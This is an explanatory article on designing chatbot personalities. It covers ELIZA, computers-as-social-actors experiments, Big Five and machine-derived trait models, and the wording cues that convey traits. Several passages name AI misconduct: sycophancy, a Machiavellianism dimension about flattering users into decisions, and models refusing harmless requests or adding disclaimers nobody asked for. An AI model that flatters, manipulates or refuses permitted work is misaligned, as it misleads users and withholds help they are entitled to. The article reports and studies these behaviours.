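# Setting a conversational agent's communication style from personality models, and the risk of manipulation

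## What it means to give a conversational agent a personality

A conversational agent, such as a chatbot or voice assistant, is software that holds a dialogue with a person in text or speech. Many designers choose how an agent talks by using a personality model, a scheme from psychology that describes people by a small set of dimensions. They pick a profile, such as very sociable and fairly careful, and turn it into instructions or examples that shape the agent's wording. The choice matters because people judge speakers by their wording, and a company can use a likeable manner to help its customers or to manipulate them.

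Suppose a traveller asks an airline's chatbot what to do about a cancelled evening flight. One version of the agent replies: "You can take the 07:15 tomorrow at no charge or have a full refund. Reply by 22:00." Another replies: "Oh no, I'm so sorry, what a rotten end to the day! I can pop you on the 07:15 tomorrow at no charge, or get you a full refund if you'd prefer. Just let me know by 22:00 and we'll sort it out!" Both replies give the same options and deadline, but most readers will picture the first agent as brisk and a little cold, and the second as sociable and kind, though perhaps too effusive. Readers infer these traits from language cues, which are features of wording such as the second reply's exclamation marks, apology, use of "we" and greater length.

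*Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) describes an earlier study whose designers wrote extraverted, introverted and neutral versions of one chatbot by hand. All three gave the same information but varied in length, emoji, exclamation marks and amount of self-disclosure. However, manner and content cannot be fully separated. For example, "I'm so sorry" is a courtesy, but taken literally it reports a feeling that the brisk reply leaves out.

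### ELIZA

People also attribute personality to machines that nobody designed to have one. The best-known example is ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. The mechanism Weizenbaum (1966) describes in *ELIZA* has no component for personality traits. The program scanned a typed sentence for keywords, split the sentence using a template attached to the most important keyword, and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", the template located "you" and "me", and a second rule put the word between them into a question: "What makes you think I hate you". If the program found no keyword, it printed a noncommittal remark or reworked something the user had typed earlier.

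Weizenbaum gave ELIZA a script that imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who turns a patient's statements back as questions. He chose this style because such a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum called this assumption the speaker's own contribution to the conversation. In the sample dialogue, the user also says that the program resembles the user's father, is "not very aggressive", does not argue, and is afraid. The user thus attributes a fairly full submissive temperament to a program that rearranged sentences. This dialogue is only one printed example, but Weizenbaum also wrote that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

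Knowing how ELIZA worked did not always stop people from treating it as a confidant. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, Weizenbaum's secretary had watched the program take shape over many months and still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Weizenbaum came to regard such reactions as a kind of delusion. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, disagrees with good reason. People constantly assign meaning to what they hear, usually from incomplete evidence, and could not hold a conversation otherwise. A user who takes ELIZA's questions as a sign of interest is interpreting the program the way people ordinarily interpret each other.

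Shrager also argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying this process and never meant to invent a chatbot. Weizenbaum's paper proposes experiments, including one that would tell people they were typing to a machine and then ask what they came to believe about it, but he never carried them out. Researchers could now run them, because Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) found an early printout of the code in Weizenbaum's archive and got it running on an emulated computer of the period, as they report in *ELIZA Reanimated*.

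### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University ran controlled experiments in a line of research they named "Computers are Social Actors". They repeated studies of how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people.

People give kinder answers to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks the same question about that person. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) describes an experiment that tested whether people are polite to computers in the same way. Each of 22 participants used a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented twenty facts about American life, gave a test, marked it, and then displayed praise for its own performance. Half the participants rated the computer on that same machine, and half on another machine across the room. Those who used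 the same machine gave higher ratings on twenty of the 22 adjectives, and their answers varied less, as one would expect if some participants were politely withholding honest complaints. All the participants were experienced computer users, and all denied that they had been, or ever would be, polite to a computer.

Reeves and Nass concluded that people respond socially to machines automatically. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, and in their account "old brains" still apply that rule unless people make an effort to override it. Their participants responded this way even though they plainly did not believe the machine was human. One objection is that people were being polite to the programmer. Reeves and Nass answered that no participant reported thinking of the programmer, and that those who used two machines assumed one programmer had written both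 programs, so politeness to the programmer would have applied equally to both machines. This answer is weakened by its reliance on what participants reported about their own thinking, because Reeves and Nass argue in the same book that people cannot report the causes of these responses.

A smaller study, *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995), matters more for agent design. It had 48 people work through a problem with a computer that gave pre-programmed replies. The dominant version used assertions and commands, displayed high confidence and always went first. The submissive version used questions and suggestions, displayed low confidence and went second. The underlying information was the same in both. Participants rated the first version as clearly more dominant and the second as clearly more submissive. Their ratings of friendliness and competence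 did not differ detectably, though with only 24 people per version the study could have missed a modest difference. A few cues were enough to produce a recognisable character of the intended kind, without any artificial intelligence.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants and found no effect. Average ratings were 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one, compared with 5.6 and 4.5 respectively in the 1994 original, which had only about ten people in each group. If ancient habits of the brain were the whole cause, the effect should not have disappeared in thirty years. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology while it is new and stop once it is ordinary, but acknowledges another possible explanation, that students who assume computers share data may have been equally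 polite to both machines.

Researchers still disagree about whether the core assumption holds. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, argue that it does, with possible exceptions such as desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that chatbots will still draw social responses because they are new and give richer social cues than a 1990s desktop, though novelty becomes a weaker reason every year. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the early experiments mostly used single sessions with fixed-rule machines, which makes them a poor guide to agents that remember a user from week to week. Heyselaar also tested only politeness toward a machine, which is a different response from reading a temperament into its wording.

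Dregger and colleagues also draw on an explanation that does not depend on how the brain evolved. People treat things as human partly because they want company and partly because they want to predict what a thing will do, and guessing at its character is an easy way to predict that. Dregger and colleagues cite a manufacturer's survey of 8,000 robot vacuum owners, which they acknowledge is unrepresentative. More than half had named the machine, and 63 percent of those said it had a personality. On this view the desktop result is not very surprising, since students who grew up with computers hardly need to imagine a character to predict what a computer will do.

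### Five traits and two judgements

If users will perceive some personality anyway, designers have a reason to choose which one, and most start from the Big Five model. The review *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents* traces the model to two origins, studies of the words that languages have for describing people and statistical analysis of personality questionnaires. These separate origins are one reason the same trait goes by different names. The definitions here follow Rahman and Desai and *Personality traits and motivational patterns of social media use*, a study of medical students.

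- Openness is curiosity and creativity.
- Conscientiousness is self-regulation: planning, pursuing goals and keeping to rules.
- Extraversion is sociability together with energy, assertiveness and positive emotion.
- Agreeableness is the tendency to seek harmonious and cooperative relationships.
- Neuroticism is a disposition to anxiety, sadness and other negative emotions; designers often work with its reverse, emotional stability.

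Each trait is a scale, and a person can fall anywhere on it. The chattier airline reply would probably score high on extraversion and agreeableness, but it gives a reader almost no evidence about openness. It is disputed whether traits found in people apply to software at all.

A second set of terms describes how users perceive the agent. Warmth is the degree to which an agent's wording leads users to infer friendliness and good intent. Competence is the degree to which users believe the agent can do what it sets out to do. Both terms come from the stereotype content model, a theory of how people judge social groups, which researchers have since applied to AI, as *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* notes. Because both are impressions, an agent can seem competent and still be wrong. Warmth is similar to agreeableness, except that it is a user's judgment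 of the agent rather than a trait the designer sets.

Users may not perceive the personality that a designer intends. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on human-sounding wording in brands' chatbots. The wording increased social presence, the sense of dealing with somebody, but had no significant total effect on perceived warmth or competence.

### Personality, style, persona and personalization

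Agent personality is the stable pattern of behaviour that users perceive in an agent. Dregger and colleagues also define it only in terms of behaviour, because they do not assume that machines are conscious. The airline's agent has a cheerful personality if travellers find it cheerful from day to day, whether they are asking about a refund or a lost suitcase, and not just in a single message.

Communication style is how something is said: its length, formality, directness or warmth. A designer can prescribe a style, such as short sentences without exclamation marks, without any personality trait in mind, but a user who meets it every time will probably infer one. People often confuse style with personality. *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives "friendly" and "concise" as examples of personality, though conciseness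 on its own is a matter of style.

A persona is a described character for the agent to adopt, often with a name, a role or a backstory, such as Marta, a fifty-two-year-old who has worked at the service desk in Lisbon for twenty years. It brings in associations that the designer may not want. Rahman and Desai cite work in which language models playing personas drifted toward gender stereotypes about occupations, repeatedly casting women as graphic designers or illustrators. A list of adjectives such as "talkative" and "cooperative" sets traits without inventing a person.

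Personalization means adapting an agent's output to what is known about a particular user. An agent with any personality can do this, for example by offering an aisle seat to a traveller who always books one. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the boundary between personalization and personality to blur, for example when a companion app personalizes the agent's personality itself by questioning a new user, connecting to that user's other accounts and generating a character to suit them.

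### From a model of personality to a user's response

Most new agents run on a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next, given the conversation so far. Developers train the model on enormous quantities of text and can then steer its manner in two main ways. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts, such as "Be brief and do not use exclamation marks". It leaves the model unchanged. ELIZA is a distant precedent, because Weizenbaum kept the script separate from the program and could replace the therapist without rewriting the program. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, perhaps several thousand warm replies to stranded travellers, and it changes the model's internal numbers. It takes more resources than a system prompt and requires access that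 outsiders often lack. Rahman and Desai cite a review of 153 papers on language models from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, which found that 130 of the papers used closed models from the GPT family.

A designer who wants a sociable airline agent starts with a personality model, which supplies the target of high extraversion. The designer puts that target into words, as a prompt or as training examples. The language model then produces replies across thousands of unscripted conversations, some of them long or angry. Finally, a user reads the replies, forms an impression and acts on it. Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, an agent meant to be sociable may only be long-winded, or a tired traveller may mistake liveliness for salesmanship.

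Rahman and Desai's experiment covers every step from setting an agent's personality to measuring how users perceive and respond to it. They used a prompt to set all five traits to low, medium or high, had 150 people each plan a trip with one of the three resulting agents, and then collected ratings. However, Dregger and colleagues complain that researchers often design a personality without systematically measuring whether users perceive it. A disappointing user response could then mean either that the trait was a bad choice or that users didn't perceive it.

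Language models also make it unsafe to assume, as the older experiments did, that an agent's manner can change while its information stays the same. Nass and colleagues could hold the information constant because they had programmed every reply in advance. A language model generates manner and content together, so an instruction to be agreeable can change what the agent tells the traveller as well as how it says it. One such change is sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy.

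## Choosing a personality model: human traits or traits found in machines

A personality model is useful to a designer only if users can perceive its dimensions in an agent's behaviour. The designer also has to be able to change one dimension without changing the others, and to measure whether users perceive the change. Suppose an airline wants its chatbot to be more assertive about rebooking deadlines. If travellers find every assertive sentence unfriendly, the designer cannot make the chatbot more assertive without making it seem less friendly, even if the model lists the two traits separately.

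Psychologists usually find personality dimensions with factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies questionnaire items whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who call a colleague talkative also tend to call her outgoing and energetic, the words probably reflect one underlying dimension, or factor, and the researcher gives it a name such as extraversion. The method can only detect dimensions on which the ratings differ. If every chatbot in a study is equally calm, no factor for calmness will appear, even if users could easily recognise a nervous one.

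### Models made for people

Dregger and colleagues describe the Big Five as one of the most common models for choosing an agent's language cues, and *FATE-5* (2026), a method for controlling the personality of language models, still uses the five traits as its settings. In *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*, Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020) explain that the word studies behind the Big Five drew on 17,953 personality terms, which psychologists collected from a dictionary in the 1930s and Lewis Goldberg later reduced to 339 adjectives. All these words described people, so researchers who rely on them cannot discover a trait that only machines have.

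The interpersonal circumplex is a smaller model that covers only how someone deals with others. It arranges manners in a circle around two axes, dominant to submissive and warm to cold. A drill sergeant is dominant and cold, an encouraging coach is dominant and warm, and a deferential shop assistant is submissive and warm. The axes cover roughly the same ground as extraversion and agreeableness. The model has no axis for carefulness or curiosity, but what a chatbot does is mostly deal with others. The model also has some early experimental support. Nass and colleagues built dominant and submissive computers in 1995, and the two differed in dominance with no detectable difference in perceived friendliness.

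The Myers-Briggs model sorts people into sixteen types by four either/or choices, such as extraversion or introversion and thinking or feeling. Each four-letter type gives a designer a ready-made character. Dregger and colleagues note that practitioners use the model although it lacks robust empirical validation. The either/or choices are a large part of the problem, since many people fall near the middle of such scales and a few changed answers can move them into another type. They also don't allow for small adjustments, and designers are usually asked for an agent that is slightly warmer or slightly less talkative. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites a study in which Myers-Briggs and Big Five profiles of the same language models did not agree.

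### How designers choose

Little is known about how designers make this choice in practice. Pradhan and Lazar (2021) reviewed the literature in *Hey Google, Do You Have a Personality?* and found little research on the decisions involved, although giving agents a personality was already common. Their examples predate ChatGPT, and designers may work differently now.

Some designers start from the Big Five and translate each trait into something an agent could do. In one proposal, agreeableness becomes empathy, and designers consider whether the agent can remember the user and offer emotional support. This translation is loose because memory is a product feature that a cold agent could also have.

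Others start from the agent's role. In workshops on healthcare agents, most practitioners designed a character that was "empathizing, trustworthy, submissive, and smart-yet-modest". One reasoned that a healthcare agent, as a supporter, would be very docile. Pradhan and Lazar doubt that designers can infer users' wishes from a role, and point out that it is unclear what a docile agent would do. The practitioners also left the agent's race, gender and politics unspecified. Pradhan and Lazar argue that users may then assume a default, probably a white Western woman.

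Large companies have also written whole personas. Microsoft's designers made the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl after analysing human conversations and finding that most of the users they wanted were young and female. Google Assistant's writers imagined a young woman from Colorado who had won $100,000 on a children's quiz show. Such a backstory can help several writers keep a character consistent, but it gives them no scale for adjusting a trait and no obvious way to measure whether users perceive the trait.

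### Ten dimensions from users' own words

Völkel and colleagues applied the psychologists' word-collecting method to voice assistants. They first asked 135 people in an online survey for five adjectives that described an assistant's personality. In a laboratory, another 30 people had Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant each carry out seven tasks, such as playing a song or telling a joke, and then described each assistant. Finally, the researchers used software to extract the adjectives and adverbs from 30,000 app-store reviews of Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana, and read samples of the reviews to check which words described the assistant's character. The three methods produced 228, 176 and 383 distinct words. Only 28 words appeared in all three sets, so a fourth method would probably have found many more words.

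The researchers added Goldberg's 339 adjectives for people, which brought the list to 870. They removed slang, ambiguous words and purely evaluative words such as "awesome", and merged synonyms, which left 349 adjectives. In a second online survey, 744 people rated the assistant they used most on every adjective, from "untypical" to "typical". A factor analysis of these ratings produced ten dimensions that did not match the Big Five. The last column of the table gives the human trait that Völkel and colleagues link to each dimension.

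| Dimension | Typical adjectives | Related Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | abusive, deceitful, manipulative | none named |
| Dysfunctional | lazy, forgetful, inoperable | none named |
| Serviceable | informative, accurate, dependable | conscientiousness, in part |
| Unstable | nervous, grumpy, temperamental | neuroticism |
| Approachable | gentle, calm, respectful | agreeableness |
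| Social-Entertaining | humorous, playful, chatty | none named |
| Social-Inclined | kind, patient, friendly | agreeableness |
| Social-Assisting | diplomatic, discreet, meticulous | agreeableness |
| Self-Conscious | assertive, creative, proud | none named |
| Artificial | synthetic, robotic, monotonous | none named |

The ten dimensions account for 49 percent of the variation in the ratings, which Völkel and colleagues consider comparable to human Big Five models. However, 86 of the 349 adjectives did not clearly belong to any one dimension, and some dimensions are hard to separate. People who rated an assistant as confrontational also tended to rate it as unstable, with a correlation of .64 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

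Several dimensions also mix character with product quality. One includes both "inoperable" and "lazy", and an assistant that people found easy to use scored lower on Unstable. The method may explain this. The 744 people rated only three assistants in total, so most of the variation must have come from differences between raters, including how much they liked the product. That would explain why most of the dimensions are clearly good or bad. No designer would aim for a dysfunctional agent, but Völkel and colleagues argue that the Dysfunctional dimension is a useful reminder that an assistant shows personality in how it reports a failure. They present the ten dimensions as a starting point and expect the structure to change as assistants improve.

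### The Artificial Personality Model

Dregger and colleagues combine human and machine dimensions in their Artificial Personality Model, which began with seven. Extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness come from the Big Five. The model omits the other two Big Five traits, neuroticism and openness, because experts in an earlier study considered them less relevant to agents. Humour and honesty come from research on human traits that the Big Five may leave out, and artificiality and serviceability come from Völkel and colleagues.

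The researchers then wrote a questionnaire for users. Most of its items describe behaviour that a user could observe, because an item such as "keeps things neat and tidy" makes little sense for a chatbot. They began with 127 items and cut the list to 90 after four experts reviewed it.

Three experiments with 395 German-speaking participants tested the model. In the first, 172 people got film recommendations from a chatbot that made aggressive, friendly or self-mocking jokes, stayed serious, or had no personality instructions. In the second, 88 people watched a video of a chatbot handling a parcel return with high, medium or low service orientation. In the third, 135 people asked a chatbot whether three emails were phishing attempts. The versions of this chatbot differed in how robotic they were. In its example greeting, the most robotic one said that it had detected a human and was calculating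 an answer, then said "Hello".

Factor analyses of the first and third experiments both found agreeableness, humour, artificiality and service orientation (the new name for serviceability). Conscientiousness appeared only in the first and honesty only in the third. The second experiment gave no stable structure, possibly because the sample was too small. Dregger and colleagues therefore propose two versions of the model. The core version has five dimensions, 14 narrower facets and 41 items. The wider research version adds conscientiousness and honesty, giving it seven dimensions, 24 facets and 69 items.

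The fifth core dimension, Machiavellianism, was not in the original plan. It groups items about manipulation and control, including one about flattering users to force them into decisions. The questionnaire is therefore one of the few personality measures that cover manipulation directly, but it can only record manipulation that users notice. In the phishing experiment, participants' general tendency to see human qualities in things predicted the Machiavellianism scores they gave the chatbot, while the version they had used made no detectable difference.

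The researchers controlled some traits better than others, which is also useful for a designer to know. Participants clearly recognised the aggressive jokes, and were less satisfied with the chatbot that made them than with the one that had no personality instructions. When the chatbot was told to be friendly, they did not reliably distinguish friendly jokes from self-mocking ones. The chatbot told to be highly service-oriented was rated no differently from the default on most measures, apparently because the underlying language model, GPT-4o, was already very service-oriented. Instructions to be robotic made the chatbot seem more machine-like but not significantly more monotonous.

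### Why extraversion disappeared

Extraversion did not form its own dimension in either factor analysis, although it is possibly the most studied trait in agents and experts had rated it among the most relevant. Its "positive energy" facet became part of agreeableness. The assertiveness items worked badly, and participants tended to reject them as unsuitable. Dregger and colleagues suggest that chatbots are hardly sociable, since users have to start the conversation, and that users do not want a machine with its own agenda. They expect sociability to matter more for agents that start conversations. They also suspect that researchers have favoured extraversion because it is easy to turn into concrete behaviour.

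This explanation is plausible, but the experiments are a weak test of it. The researchers deliberately varied humour, service orientation and artificiality, and all three emerged as dimensions, but they did not deliberately vary extraversion. If chatbots differ little in extraversion, a factor analysis is unlikely to identify it as a dimension. Nass and colleagues built a dominant computer and showed that users can perceive at least part of the trait when a designer includes it. The safer conclusion is that extraversion explains little of how users judge ordinary task chatbots.

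The third experiment also tested a human questionnaire, the short form of the Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2-S). If its items for a trait measure the same thing, people's answers to them should agree. Cronbach's alpha measures this agreement, normally on a scale from 0 to 1, and Dregger and colleagues took .50 as the absolute minimum. Only openness reached this, at .53. Conscientiousness scored .46, agreeableness and neuroticism .42, and extraversion .25. When the researchers looked for five factors, the first one mixed items from four traits. Participants also rejected the human items as unsuitable more often, an average of 31 times per item against 20 for the new questionnaire.

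The comparison somewhat favours the new questionnaire, because its scales contained the items that had held together in the same data, while the BFI-2-S was scored on its original scales. Even so, an alpha of .25 is far too low for a designer to rely on. Researchers who used the BFI-2-S to check an "extraverted" chatbot in an experiment could easily miss a change that users had noticed, or report one that was mostly noise.

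### What language models answer about themselves

Other studies give the questionnaire to the language model instead of the user. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) first checked whether the questions made sense for a language model. The original human items did not pass this check, but items adapted for language models did. The researchers then gave the best adapted questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits correlated so strongly with each other, at .92 or above, that they were practically one trait.

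Sensible questions therefore do not guarantee a sensible set of traits. This is probably because developers train most assistants toward the same helpful manner, so kindness, diligence and calm rise together. Zierahn and colleagues found signs of this when they compared models before and after such training and saw that it moved scores toward socially desirable traits. They also argue in *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026) that language models do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality.

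The five human personality factors can appear when a language model plays many different people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) prompted models with a wide range of personas and failed to reproduce the factors. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) instead trained models to simulate survey respondents and recovered the factors, even on questions withheld from training. Such training is useful for simulating a population, but an airline's chatbot is a single character, and its designer needs to know how travellers will perceive it.

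Contreras tried to avoid human traits altogether. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and had 25 models answer each item 30 times. The answers formed five factors:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user, structuring answers and engaging with the request.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment.
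- Boldness: being original, confident and opinionated.
- Guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and further offers.

These factors held up when Contreras split the data in half or removed one developer's models at a time. He then collected 2,500 ordinary replies from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five traits. The models' descriptions of themselves barely matched the human ratings, with an average correlation of .09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40, but even that figure is uncertain because there were only 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) likewise found that Big Five self-reports were consistent but hardly predicted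 behaviour. People and automated raters agreed moderately well about the replies, so the five factors may still be good names for what users perceive. But a designer has to measure them by asking people rather than the models.

### New traits or new names

Dregger and colleagues object that many machine dimensions are human traits under new names. Three of the ten that Völkel and colleagues found are close to agreeableness. Another research group began with eight machine dimensions and later used only five, two of which it called conscientiousness and neuroticism. Renaming creates a practical problem, because a designer who sets "social-inclined" instead of "agreeable" cannot easily use decades of research on how agreeable people talk.

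Contreras's factors are open to the same objection. He reports that they are distinct from the Big Five because no correlation between the two sets remained significant after he corrected for the number of comparisons. But the largest correlation was .53, which is substantial, and 25 models are too few to rule out a real overlap.

The objection does not apply to every trait. Völkel and colleagues found an artificiality trait, as did Dregger and colleagues in both of their factor analyses that gave a usable result, and no Big Five trait describes seeming robotic. Guardedness also has no obvious human equivalent, and Contreras's raters were more consistent on it than on any other trait.

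Keeping the human name for a trait can also mislead. In the new questionnaire, agreeableness includes trust, and one trust item is "The system believes everything the user says". This is harmless credulity in a person, but it is close to sycophancy in an agent that gives advice. A designer who aims for the highest agreeableness score would partly be aiming for an agent that never doubts its users. This facet would be better with a new name.

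Dregger and colleagues propose comparing new dimensions with established ones to see whether the new ones add anything. For example, if guardedness predicts which agents users abandon better than the Big Five does, it should count as a separate dimension. Until researchers have made such comparisons, a designer can avoid much of the dispute by using different tools to set a style and to check it. Human trait words are reasonable for setting a style, because language models learned from text in which people describe each other with those words. "Talkative" can be a clear instruction even if extraversion never appears as a factor in ratings of chatbots. To check the result, it is better to ask users about the agent's observable behaviour. Dregger and colleagues also recommend a comparison group that uses the same language model without personality instructions, because otherwise a designer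 may attribute to the instructions a manner that the model already had.

A designer can also do without a trait model. Völkel, Kempf and Hussmann (2020), in *Personalised Chats with Voice Assistants*, gave 26 people the driver's half of several conversations in a car and asked them to write the ideal assistant's lines. For a simple phone call, everyone wrote short, functional replies. Their replies differed much more when the driver was alone on a four-hour drive. Nine had the assistant ask whether the driver wanted to chat, while two did not want it to start a conversation. When the driver asked for yet another McDonald's, ten had the assistant object on health grounds. The sample was small and came from a university, but the exercise produced usable dialogue and, unlike a trait profile, showed which moments of a conversation people wanted to handle differently.

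## Turning a trait into wording

A chatbot can show extraversion only through its wording, so a designer has to decide which language cues to use. Researchers usually take these cues from studies in which psychologists collected people's essays, emails and recorded conversations, gave those people a personality questionnaire, and looked for wording that went with each trait. Extraverts, for example, tend to write and speak more, refer to themselves more often and use simpler words.

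Mairesse and Walker (2007), in *PERSONAGE*, warn that such findings may not carry over to a machine. The correlations are weak, so a single cue may be too faint to notice in one sentence. They come from essays and casual conversation, which are unlike the narrow exchanges that most agents handle. Most of the studies also compared people's wording with how they rated their own personality, while a designer needs to know what personality readers perceive.

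Some researchers have tested cues on agents. Ahmad, Siemon and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework of Personality Cues for Conversational Agents*, collected 148 cues from 22 publications, most of them about animated characters that gesture as well as speak. More than 90 of the cues concern extraversion. They found no verbal cues for openness and only one for high conscientiousness, the frequent use of fillers such as "you know" and "I mean". That cue is doubtful because another publication in the review linked fillers in speech to low conscientiousness.

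The table combines cues from these two works with the chatbot scripts that Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2022) wrote for *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*. The conscientiousness column is the least certain because it rests mostly on how participants described two of those chatbots, neither of which was designed to seem conscientious.

| Cue | High extraversion | High agreeableness | High conscientiousness |
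|---|---|---|---|
| Length | long, with restatements | long, with restatements | short |
| Emoji | hearts and happy faces | no clear evidence | none |
| Hedges | few softeners ("sort of"), many emphasisers ("really") | no clear evidence | no clear evidence |
| Self-disclosure | frequent "I", mentions of own interests | no clear evidence | little |
| Praise | compliments, many positive words | positive content, expressions of feeling | no clear evidence |
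| Directness | confident, sometimes commanding | suggestions in place of assertions | straight to the point |
| Structure | simple sentences, changes of topic | questions to the user | formal, focused on the task |

Extraversion and agreeableness share several cues, including longer replies and positive wording. A designer who uses these cues to make an agent seem more extraverted should expect users to find it more agreeable too.

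### PERSONAGE

Mairesse and Walker's program, PERSONAGE, recommended restaurants in New York. It was built before large language models, when a text generator had to assemble each sentence by rule. It started from a content plan, which listed a claim and the facts that supported it. In one plan, the claim was that Le Marais was the best restaurant, and the supporting facts were that it was French, had good food, good service and decent decor, and cost 44 dollars.

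Twenty-nine parameters controlled how the program turned the plan into sentences. Most had a low or high setting for each end of the extraversion scale. The program first selected and ordered the facts. It then chose sentence patterns, joined them, and inserted hedges, tag questions such as "isn't it?" and negations such as "not nasty" for "nice". Finally, it chose between synonyms according to how common they were. Mairesse and Walker set verbosity, positive content and common words high and negation low for an extraverted reply, and reversed these settings for an introverted one.

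One introverted reply opened with "Err" and continued "it seems to me that Le Marais isn't as bad as the others". An extraverted one began "Basically, actually, I am sure you would like Le Marais" and then listed every fact in the plan, praising the food twice. Three expert judges imagined that a friend had given each reply and rated it from 1 (very introverted) to 7 (very extraverted). These two scored 1.83 and 6.17. Across 40 replies of each kind, the averages were 2.96 and 5.98, and 89 percent fell on the intended side of the midpoint. The judges read twelve versions of the same recommendation before rating any, so they could notice differences more easily than a user who sees one reply. A later paper, *Trainable Generation of Personality Traits* (Mairesse and Walker, 2011), reports that people could recognise the extremes of all five traits in the program's output.

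The judges may have been responding to content as much as to manner. Mairesse and Walker also generated 160 replies with random settings and trained statistical models to predict the ratings. The number of facts was the most important feature in one model, which predicted higher extraversion ratings for replies with four or more. The introverted reply above leaves out the cuisine, the food and the price. Some of the randomly generated replies changed the facts: one gave the price as "around 44 dollars", and another described the restaurant only as "somewhat expensive". Mairesse and Walker argue that the replies keep their meaning at the level of the speaker's goal, since every version still recommends the restaurant, but a diner with forty dollars to spend needs to know the price.

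### Scripted chatbots and the problem of introversion

Researchers can separate manner from content by writing every reply themselves. Völkel and colleagues did this for a chatbot that asked people about stressful events in their day. They wrote an average version first, then adapted its lines to make an extraverted and an introverted one. The extraverted chatbot used the participant's name, emoji, several exclamation marks in a row and spellings such as "perfecttt", and said it liked meeting other chatbots. The introverted one used "I am" instead of "I'm", "transpire" instead of "happen" and no emoji, and said it liked reading. All three asked the same seven questions about stress.

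The content still differed slightly. For example, the introverted chatbot asked users to set goals after they had read a feedback report on their stress, because introverts tend to use goal-oriented language.

Thirty-four people used each chatbot for four days, with the feedback report on the fourth, and then rated its extraversion from 1 to 5. The extraverted chatbot scored 4.01, the average one 3.41 and the introverted one 3.32. The last two scores did not differ detectably, and both were slightly above the human average of 3.23. When participants described the extraverted chatbot in their own words, they used words related to agreeableness 42 times and words related to extraversion only 20 times. They noticed the introverted chatbot's formality and brevity but took them as signs of conscientiousness, using descriptions such as "professional" and "straight to the point".

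Völkel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's task made it hard for it to seem introverted. It messaged people every day to ask about their lives, whereas a truly introverted chatbot might wait for the user to start. People also show introversion by speaking quietly or avoiding eye contact, which a text chatbot cannot do. Brevity is also ambiguous, because it can seem reserved coming from a friend but usually seems efficient coming from software.

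PERSONAGE produced replies that judges found introverted, but it did so through hesitation, negativity and omitted facts. Few companies would let a chatbot say that their product "isn't as bad as the others", so the cues that convey introversion most clearly in text may be ones a service agent cannot use.

### What readers infer from a few words

Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer (2024), in *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*, tested how little wording it takes to change an impression. They showed 168 people nine posts in the style of Twitter, each with a reply that participants believed a bot had written. In one, somebody despairs over a noisy new graphics card, and the bot explains that the noise is harmless. The researchers compared four versions of the replies:

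- The plain version gave only the explanation.
- The social version first added words such as "Oh no! I'm sorry to hear that."
- The responsive version first repeated the user's point as a question: "Your graphics card is making an unbearable noise?"
- The combined version added both.

Each participant saw one version and rated the bot on scales from 1 to 7. A dagger in the table marks a detectable difference from the plain version.

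| Rating | Plain | Social | Responsive | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2.74 | 3.95† | 3.41 | 4.26† |
| Agreeableness | 3.95 | 4.90† | 3.67 | 3.94 |
| Openness | 2.86 | 3.97† | 3.58 | 3.51 |
| Neuroticism | 1.76 | 2.29† | 2.34† | 2.60† |
| Conscientiousness | 5.97 | 5.49 | 5.62 | 5.22† |
| Warmth | 2.29 | 3.84† | 2.63 | 3.57† |
| Competence | 5.45 | 5.43 | 5.15 | 5.10 |
| Trust | 4.99 | 4.97 | 4.77 | 4.52 |

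A few sympathetic words changed the ratings of four traits at once, with the largest effect on warmth. They did not detectably change the ratings of conscientiousness, competence or trust. Heppner and colleagues think competence and trust ratings stayed the same because the bots had no real task at which to succeed or fail, so the result may not apply to an agent that handles someone's money.

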